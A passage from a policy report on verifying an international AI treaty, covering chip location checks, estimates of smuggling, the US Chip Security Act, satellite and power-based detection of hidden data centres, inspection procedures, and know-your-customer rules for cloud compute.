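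Finally, governments need a rule about who receives the result. According to *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a new location-checking chip, existing schemes report only whether a chip is inside its authorised region and leave enforcement to the exporter, a regulator or an inspector. Under export control, an alert would go to Washington or Nvidia, and a host state such as Malaysia might be told last. A shared system could notify the host state and the treaty body at the same time and tell everyone else only whether the chip is in its authorised region, which would also avoid circulating its exact address.

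### CSET's comparison of the methods

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, published a detailed comparison in 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen reviewed five categories of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which uses GPS satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or pings

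They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS should at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

Avellar and Grunewald agree that video is unreliable, since owners can stage it or replace it with AI-generated footage. But they rate highly a variant of the mail-in inspection in which an auditor picks a chip at random and the owner has to return it at short notice. This is hard to do if the chip is in another country.

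CSET then compared the cost-effectiveness of the two remaining methods, pings and physical inspections. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated for each one what a method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, so changing one or two assumptions inside the model would probably not reverse the ranking. CSET concludes that the best system would probably use pings with a small number of physical inspections. Feldgoise sees the inspections as especially useful for following up.

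Feldgoise says in the study that pings have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He expects them to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs.

"Diverted chips per dollar" is also a measure for export control. Under a treaty, the country breaking the rules may be able to afford to attack the chips' keys. That possibility justifies more inspections than CSET's ranking suggests.

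### How many chips go astray

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. According to Tavenner, the estimated total of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 amounts to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

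Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then be sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the diversions and the resales separately. It ran simulations with many different values for the uncertain quantities. Agreement between the two estimates would be only partly reassuring, because both start from cases that police or journalists discovered. Those cases, which include more than ten smuggling schemes, give only a minimum for the total. Feldgoise points out that nobody knows whether 50% or 90% of the trade remains hidden. If 50% is hidden, the true total is twice what investigators have found, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times as much.

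Shipping records show only a small part of chip smuggling. C4ADS traced 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The Super Micro indictment alone concerns $2.5 billion, nearly 190 times as much. It was one of two unrelated cases in March 2026 that, according to *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026), show how shell companies, fake compliance audits and Southeast Asian intermediaries defeat export controls. Indictments are only accusations, but a register would have to withstand the kind of deception they describe.

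Nvidia has changed its account of chip diversion. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers monitored themselves carefully. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not knowingly diverted anything.

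Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but was still investigating. He said that data centres often keep new computers in boxes for weeks or months, and that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to look inside them. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Pings would not have helped check those boxes, but an inspector with a list of serial numbers and a right to open them would have.

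Nvidia's sales figures are also a poor guide to where its chips are. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there (Caro 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*).

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters check where their chips go. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could use software, hardware or physical methods, according to the bill text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The options include pings and periodic on-site audits.

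Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because owners who know when inspectors will come can prepare for them. This is a serious flaw if Commerce chooses audits, since the sampling formula is of little use when owners can replace missing chips before a visit. Commerce could fix it by requiring random visits at short notice.

The act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills on the day of Huang's hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators then added the act to the annual defence bill, whose text came out on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill was due before the House Rules Committee the next day and would then go to both chambers for final votes.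 Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, replied in November that Nvidia staff had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment, so this account rests on the word of a supporter of the bill. But in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country they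 are in. The association's claim of potential infeasibility therefore looks too strong, though tracking does seem to be untested against determined smugglers.

The association's members also fear losing exports. Three companies that develop tracking technology argued in a letter to Congress that better checks would instead speed up export approvals and increase sales. The companies acknowledged that they would benefit themselves, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik relaying NBC.

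R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns that compulsory tracking would also create a security risk by giving attackers a new target, and complains that the defence bill left little room for debate. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* answers that the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. The clause it quotes is weaker, because it only prevents the act from being read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, and a company remains free to add one.

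### What an American rule would mean for a shared regime

An American tracking rule would put in place much of what a treaty needs: landmark servers in many countries, chips with working keys, and some evidence of how often chips fail the location test even when they are where the register says. For this reason, Avellar and Grunewald recommend export control as a testing ground. Host governments would also gain experience in handling foreign queries, which they could use to negotiate better terms.

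But the rule would cover only chips that leave the United States, where most new computing power ends up, so most of the world's capacity would remain unchecked. It would give American officials a good deal of information about other countries' data centres without giving China any about American ones.

It could also make Chinese participation harder to secure. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The next month Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some chip shipments, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the Chip Security Act as a sign that Washington may want to monitor exported chips throughout their use.

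A system that only measures distance can't switch off a chip, and engineers from both sides could examine its code to confirm this. Features added later might be able to disable chips. Foster intends to propose a law under which advanced processors would need a licence that is verified before they can connect. *5G CATS* proposes building enforcement into the hardware. Either would be much harder for smugglers to defeat than a simple ping, but Chinese officials could reasonably describe both as an American off-switch in Chinese data centres.

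A treaty would probably have to separate locating chips from disabling them, and apply the same checks to both sides. Servers that China trusts would then measure how long chips in Texas take to respond, under the same rules that American-trusted servers follow for chips in Guizhou. The US government has shown little sign of wanting that, and an export-control law doesn't require it to accept such checks.

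## Pooling information to find undeclared chips

Pings and random inspections only check chips listed in the register, so they can't find undeclared ones. Investigators have to find those by looking for what a large group of chips needs: a building, electricity, cooling, a seller and staff.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the hardest of their three tasks. Inspectors who lose confidence in a monitored data centre can cut its power, and governments that lose track of new chips can halt production at the few factories that make them. Both steps are drastic but would work, and there is no equivalent for a data centre that nobody knows about. The search gets easier if states track every new chip from the factory, because hidden stocks then can't grow and states have to find them only once.

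Existing proposals focus more on monitoring declared data centres than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance, five include monitoring of electricity use, and five include protection for whistleblowers. Two have no method for finding hidden chips, although one would ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and the other those above 10²⁷ FLOP.

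### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Intelligence agencies, companies that sell images | Small, buried or disguised sites |
| Electricity records | Utilities and grid operators | Sites with their own generators |
| Building and air-quality permits | Local governments | Secret state projects, countries that don't publish permits |
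| Customs and sales records | Customs offices, makers of chips and servers, distributors | Smuggled chips, purchases through front companies |
| Informants and intercepted messages | National intelligence agencies | Isolated networks, small teams |
| Whistleblowers' reports | Employees, contractors, suppliers | Projects with few or very loyal staff |

States can take satellite images of each other without permission. Aircraft give a closer view but need access to the other country's airspace, and getting electricity records requires help from its utilities. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty, think states would share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

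They also expect sales records to help find secret government projects, since even those have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Smuggled chips are an exception, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its estimate of Chinese holdings.

Intercepted internet traffic is of limited use for finding undeclared chips, because the heavy traffic during a training run passes between chips inside the building, on a network the operator can disconnect from the outside world. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling equipment, even underground, but they have to be near the site. They can therefore help confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a whole country.

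### How small a site can outsiders find?

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. The figure comes from a test in which software that recognises data centres in images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller sites.

Cooling equipment explains most of the difference. A 10 MW data centre fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, and only about 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower. Smaller data centres can use the same equipment as their neighbours:

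| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Large site with major electrical equipment | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |

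A satellite detection limit that is adequate for one treaty could be far too coarse for another. If a treaty bans only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a site too small for satellites to detect would need more than three years to break it. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a site of that size could exceed the limit in little more than a day. These times assume, as Scher and colleagues do, that chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half their theoretical speed.

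Better algorithms make detection harder, because a given model takes fewer chips to train each year. The treaty would have to lower its limit to keep up, and inspectors would then be looking for sites that resemble ordinary buildings such as hotels.

Electricity records have the same problem. Data centres use a lot of power at a steady rate, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. A hidden site drawing 0.1 MW would be hard to pick out, because millions of ordinary American businesses each draw about that much.

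Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW limit is rough, because it rests on one public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but some larger sites could be hard to recognise. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, and such a building probably draws more than 10 MW.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. An owner could avoid using the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, while 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

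*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. At a depth of 35 metres, even a gentle current would spread the cluster's heat so widely that satellites couldn't tell the warming from natural variation. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect them, which would usually put it inside the country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms make the same sound, so hearing it would not show that a data centre was there.

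The site would be much easier to notice during construction. Only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables it would need, and ships normally broadcast their positions. Ships would also have to return repeatedly for repairs. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would do better to put the chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

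Satellite searches should begin well before a treaty does, because archived images can show when a factory acquired new chillers, even if nobody suspected the factory at the time.

### What public sources have found

Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres shows how much researchers can find without secret intelligence. When it launched in November 2025, it covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Koopmanschap and Barten still used the 15% figure in July 2026, but by 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

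Its researchers start with news reports, company announcements and satellite images. In one case they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They look for sites that have cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

They then estimate the site's power from its cooling. At a Google data centre in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The capacity listed in a permit was almost exactly the same. They estimate the number of chips from the site's power and what they know about the owner's chip purchases.

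Each source can mislead on its own. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got a power estimate of 1,500 MW, which was implausible for a building of that size. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

The catalogue is much less complete outside the United States, but it includes DayOne's site at Nusajaya in Malaysia, the fifth largest known by power, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. In China, Epoch AI has studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates its capacity at roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American site with the most computing power.

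The catalogue probably still gives no location for more than half of the world's capacity, though few of the owners are likely to be hiding it. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and expects to miss many below 100 MW, although satellites are supposed to work for sites as small as 10 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also covers the largest sites. Public researchers can give a treaty body a good start on big data centres, but governments would have to do most of the work on smaller ones.

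### What combining the evidence adds

A cheating state could divide its chips among many existing factories and offices instead of building a new data centre. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) models such a network in the United States. In the model, the state hides each group of chips at a site that uses more than five times as much electricity as the chips do. Smaller groups can be hidden at more sites, but the state needs more groups to finish a training run within two years.

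Suppose a country has 5,000 possible hiding places and ten of them contain undeclared chips. Inspectors choosing at random would have to visit about 1,300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The draft treaty allows 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, which would give them a 4% chance.

Suppose satellite images flag eight of the ten sites with hidden chips, along with 5% of the sites without them. That produces a list of about 258 sites. If electricity records are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated to those in the satellite data, about 19 sites will appear on both lists, and six of those will contain hidden chips. Inspectors could visit all 19 within one year's allowance.

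Real evidence would not combine so neatly. The error rates here are invented, and probably too optimistic for 1 MW sites. The two methods would also make some of the same errors, since a refrigerated warehouse has both large chillers and a steady demand for power. A cheater who builds underground and generates electricity there could defeat both methods. A sales record or a whistleblower's report may add more than another physical measurement, because such evidence doesn't depend on what the building looks like or how it gets its power.

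The chance of detection matters even if inspectors never find anything. A state that weighs costs and benefits will cheat only if:

chance of being caught × penalty < chance of escaping × gain

To deter cheating, the penalty would have to be at least 24 times the gain if the chance of being caught were 4%, but only equal to the gain if the chance were 50%. But a government may see enormous value in being the first to build a much more powerful AI, and no plausible sanction would match that.

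### Following a suspicion through Article X

Article X of the draft treaty sets out how members would use scattered evidence to bring about an inspection. Suppose a technician finds 20,000 undeclared H100s in a disused hall at an aluminium smelter in a member state.

1. **The tip.** The technician reports the chips to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's permanent organisation, through a confidential channel that also accepts anonymous reports. Members must prevent retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, and offer them asylum. Confidentiality clauses in their contracts don't apply to such reports.
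2. **Consolidation.** The body's Information Consolidation division checks the register and finds no data centre at the smelter. Members send what they have. Satellite images show new chillers on the roof, and a distributor's records show 2,500 eight-chip servers going to a company with no declared site. The electricity records are less helpful, because a smelter uses so much power that another 20 MW hardly shows.
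3. **The request.** A member asks for a challenge inspection, an idea that the draft takes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could first demand an explanation, which the suspected state would have to provide within five days, but this would warn the owners.
4. **The vote.** The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, must approve the inspection by consensus.
5. **Access.** The state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, other members may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it.
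6. **The inspection.** Both the suspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the team. The inspectors tell the Council only what bears on the treaty.

If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the state to give up chips, or call for sanctions.

The 24-hour delay would matter little at the smelter, because 2,500 servers would be difficult to move past observers. But 100 H100s fit in 13 servers, which could leave in one van before observers arrived. The procedure is therefore weakest at the same small sites that satellites can't detect.

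### When a great power says no

Either the United States or China can block an inspection on its own territory or an ally's. Each can also stop the Council from finding a violation afterwards. The two countries with the greatest ability to cheat would therefore be the only ones that could refuse an inspection without breaking the treaty.

Scher and colleagues partly answer this by having both countries run their own verification programmes, which the Council can't stop. A veto would also look suspicious. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a treaty can presume a state has broken the rules if it won't cooperate. But Washington still couldn't tell from suspicion alone whether a building in Guizhou contained AI chips or military equipment that China had good reason to hide.

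The draft provides a way around the Council. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. These are a last resort, normally taken after sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both countries also have vetoes. The Council reviews each action only after it has begun. The draft therefore requires more agreement to visit a building than to attack it, which seems unwise.

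A better rule might let the United States and China each inspect the other a few times a year, with no right to veto. Each would then have to accept some risk of espionage at its military sites. Without such a rule, the inspection system would work much better against smaller states than against the two countries whose rivalry it is meant to manage.

### False alarms and planted evidence

Most suspicious buildings would contain no hidden chips. Even in the favourable example above, this was true of 13 of the 19 sites on the final list. A visit to a paper mill does little harm, but repeated accusations could persuade a government that the real purpose of the visits was harassment or industrial espionage.

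The annual limit of 20 protects states from this, but a cheating state could use up its allowance by installing large chillers at empty buildings to attract inspectors. A rival could send false tips to get inspectors into a weapons laboratory. The veto offers some protection against such abuse, which is the best argument for keeping it in some form.

Investigators can guard against forgery by seeking evidence that the accuser doesn't control. If one government supplies a satellite photograph of a building, the treaty body can buy another from a commercial company, compare it with older images, and check chip sales records. A forger would then have to fake the sales records and the building's history too. This works best for large sites in countries where building permits are public, and worst for a small site on a closed military base.

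### Secret sources

Intelligence agencies are often unwilling to share everything they know. An agency that reveals an intercepted message may lose access to the network it came from, and revealing a detail may expose the person who supplied it. Under the third-party rule, a government needs the originator's consent to pass on shared information, so it may hold a warning it isn't free to share. Baker and colleagues list the difficulty of letting outsiders check intelligence claims among the main disadvantages of relying on national intelligence.

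An agency that learns of a secret site from an informant could give the treaty body only the site's coordinates, and the body could then look for signs of the site in commercial satellite images. Other states could judge the images without knowing who gave the tip. If the site had no visible signs, the agency would have to choose between protecting its source and proving its case.

A more serious problem is that Article X requires the treaty body to protect whistleblowers' identities but also to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese cluster, her report could go straight to Beijing, and American intelligence about the same site would go there too. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have good reason to stay silent unless the draft exempted information about sources from this sharing requirement.

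Asylum would help only people who could leave. Scher and colleagues considered paying whistleblowers but worried that governments would see this as paying citizens to betray their country. They expect whistleblowers to be very useful for international verification, even for finding a cluster of 16 chips. That seems optimistic, because one or two people could run a cluster that small.

The draft protects satellites and other national technical means more firmly. Members may not interfere with one another's monitoring or deliberately conceal things from it, a rule with precedents in Cold War arms control. Jamming a satellite or camouflaging cooling equipment would be a violation even if nobody knew what was being hidden. Ordinary buildings are harder to judge. Amazon has a commercial data centre design without visible fans, and a state that copied it to hide chips could say it had simply chosen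 the same kind of building.

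## Sharing data on rented compute and large training runs

A register that lists a chip's location correctly still doesn't show who is using the chip, because the owner may be a cloud company with thousands of tenants. To learn who uses the chips and for what, governments need the cloud companies' records.

Cloud companies already keep most of these records for billing, running their data centres and catching fraud. Ansari lists the chip types, chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour), how the chips are networked, network traffic and power use. The company also knows who pays, but it usually can't see the work itself because contracts keep the customer's code and data private. Some companies offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look.

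Compute providers have to assume a level of efficiency to convert chip-hours into FLOP, because they don't know the true one. At 40% efficiency, an H100 does about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so 10 million chip-hours are about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If providers in one country assume 40% and those in another assume the theoretical maximum, the same rental will look 2.5 times as large in the second country. It would be safer for states to exchange chip-hours for each type of chip and do the conversion in one place.

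### Know-your-customer rules

Banks must establish who their customers are and who controls them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. A provider would collect the customer's name, proof of incorporation, address, directors and tax number. It would identify the beneficial owners (anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control of it), check the answers against government registries, and ask what the compute is for and whether the customer sublets any of it.

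Only customers whose total FLOP exceeded a threshold would go through these checks. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. Providers would track each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks. They would report a customer to the government only if it matched a high-risk profile, for example because its funding was unclear or it had strong links to a country of concern.

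Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more. Orders for thousands of chips also tend to go through sales staff, who may already check that the customer can pay. The scheme should therefore cost much less than its equivalent in banking. It also has an advantage over export controls on hardware, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas chips can't be recalled after export.

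American banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting their money across several days or banks to stay below the threshold. An AI developer could avoid reporting in the same way by splitting its computing among several providers.

Know-your-customer rules also don't cover companies that train models on their own chips. Google, which owns the most AI chips, has no provider that could report on it. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might keep the same records about themselves, but a government would then again have to rely on self-reported figures.

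### One customer in three countries

Suppose three countries each require compute providers to report any customer that passes 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer rents 10,000 H100s from one provider in each country and runs them for 116 days at 40% efficiency. Each provider sells the developer 27.8 million chip-hours, or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the threshold, but each provider sees too little to trigger even the 50% warning.

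| Day | FLOP seen by each provider | Combined FLOP | What the combined figure would trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 50% warning |
| 77 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 80% warning |
| 97 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Report |
| 116 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | (work finished) |

To produce the combined column, the three countries would need to share four things:

- A customer identifier that is the same everywhere. National tax numbers won't do, because the developer has a different one in each country. Finance already uses an international code for companies, the Legal Entity Identifier, which could serve.
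- Ownership data. The developer may rent through a different subsidiary in each country, so every record needs the identifier of the ultimate parent as well as the customer's own.
- Running totals. Each provider would file chip-hours by chip type, probably every week. If it filed every 90 days, like the draft treaty's chip register, the first filing would show 93% of the threshold and the second would come two months after the work had finished.
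- A matching service that groups the records by parent, adds them up and alerts all three governments when a total passes a warning level.

The service wouldn't need to tell providers about each other's customers, which matters because American antitrust law may restrict competitors from exchanging such information. US authorities have said, however, that well-designed sharing about cyber threats is unlikely to be a problem. Egan and Heim also point to privacy-preserving methods that can find common customers without revealing the rest of each list. For the longer term, they propose an intergovernmental body for compute controls, modelled on the one that sets standards against money laundering.

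A match would justify asking questions, but it wouldn't prove that a large training run took place. The developer might have used the compute to run finished models or for unrelated projects. Egan and Heim estimate that even when all the compute goes into developing one model, the total can be two to four times what the final training run uses, because developers experiment first. The 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the example could therefore include a final run of only 3 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

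Front companies are harder to deal with, because if three apparently unrelated firms rent the chips, their records show no common parent and the service won't add their usage together. Egan and Heim hoped that an American rule requiring companies to disclose their beneficial owners would help, but the US Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025. Investigators could look for other links, such as shared funding or heavy traffic between the three accounts, since the parts of a divided training run have to exchange results. A reseller such as Megaspeed creates the opposite problem, because many customers' work may appear under one name unless the reseller files records too.

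A provider in a fourth country that files no reports would also leave a gap. Egan and Heim warn that strict American rules could drive privacy-minded customers to such countries.

### Which reporting rules are in force

| Rule | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US order of October 2023 | Training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, or cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast networking | Revoked in January 2025 |
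| US customer-identification proposal of January 2024 | Foreign customer of an American cloud company | Not final when the order fell |
| US remote-access rule | More than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) for companies based in China and certain other countries | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | In force; the developer notifies the European Commission |
| Draft treaty, Article IV | Report above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Proposal only |

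The American plan to identify cloud customers began as a measure against cyberattacks. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order extended the plan to foreign customers who train large AI models. Commerce had only proposed the identity checks when Trump, back in office, revoked the 2023 order, though Ansari writes that the order "imposed" them.

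Until November 2026, US export rules did not stop foreign data centres from renting chips to Chinese companies. BIS had decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule narrows that exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A data centre that starts doing so later also needs a licence, even if it bought its chips long before.

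This know-your-customer rule concerns the customer's nationality and how much capacity the customer can use at once, and doesn't require a running total of FLOP. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. That definition doesn't seem to cover a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected companies. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. A provider that can't see its customer's work will find it hard to tell whether the customer qualifies for this exemption.

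Chinese companies' access to chips inside the United States is a bigger gap. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has allowed Chinese companies to use Nvidia hardware in American data centres, as it did under Biden. Two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act in June 2026, but according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), the bill would allow, but not require, providers to report suspected misuse to Commerce.

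An earlier rule already requires some of this information for chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows into China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, requires the buyer to run know-your-customer checks and the licence applicant to list certain remote users.

### What Article IV would require

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further than any of these national rules. Under Article IV, a state would have to report every training run above 10²² FLOP in its territory before the run began. That threshold is one ten-thousandth of the one in the 2023 American order.

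The report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. During the run, the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The body would share information about the run with the American and Chinese governments.

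Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal unless the technical body made an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars. A second limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models from before mid-2025 that exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. The weights of many are public, so the treaty couldn't stop people from using them, but it could forbid major changes.

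Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they base the limits on FLOP instead. The drawback is that a French or Indian developer would have to show its code to both American and Chinese officials to train even a small model. The draft bars inspectors from taking data away, but they could still remember what they read.

### Checking a declared run

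Workload classification is the easiest check because it uses measurements that cloud companies can already make. Software analyses power use, network traffic and how busy the chips' cores and memory are to infer whether the customer is training a model. Ansari cites tests in which such software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

Nobody in those tests tried to fool the software, and Ansari finds no systematic tests in which anyone did. Even software that is 95% accurate can raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rented clusters are doing undeclared training, and the software correctly classifies 95% of those clusters and 95% of the rest. It will flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 of the 980 that are not doing undeclared training.

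Under a treaty, another state would want to know that the declared run happened as described and that the same chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job alone:

1. Security features in the chips keep logs of what the chips did, for confidential analysis. This gives the most detailed view, but states would have to trust whoever made the chips and might have to replace insecure ones.
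2. Network taps, which both sides have examined, copy the data that passes between chips and look for anything that doesn't fit the declared work. Some versions would work with existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware around them.
3. Sensors measure power use and similar quantities to estimate how much computing took place, while inspectors re-run parts of the declared work on trusted chips.
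4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence agencies investigate on their own.

Re-running relies on checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. Inspectors choose a stretch between two checkpoints at random. They repeat the training from the first checkpoint, using the same code and data, and compare their result with the second. Tiny rounding differences are normal, so both sides would have to agree in advance on how close a match must be.

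The sampling formula for missing chips also applies to training runs. If a developer has falsified 1% of a run's 10,000 stretches, re-running a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of catching the falsification and uses 3% of the original compute. A trusted cluster of 100 H100s would finish this check in about nine days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP but would need more than two years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a treaty that allowed larger runs would need larger trusted clusters. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheater might design code and data to pass such partial checks, and they list better tests for this as an open research problem.

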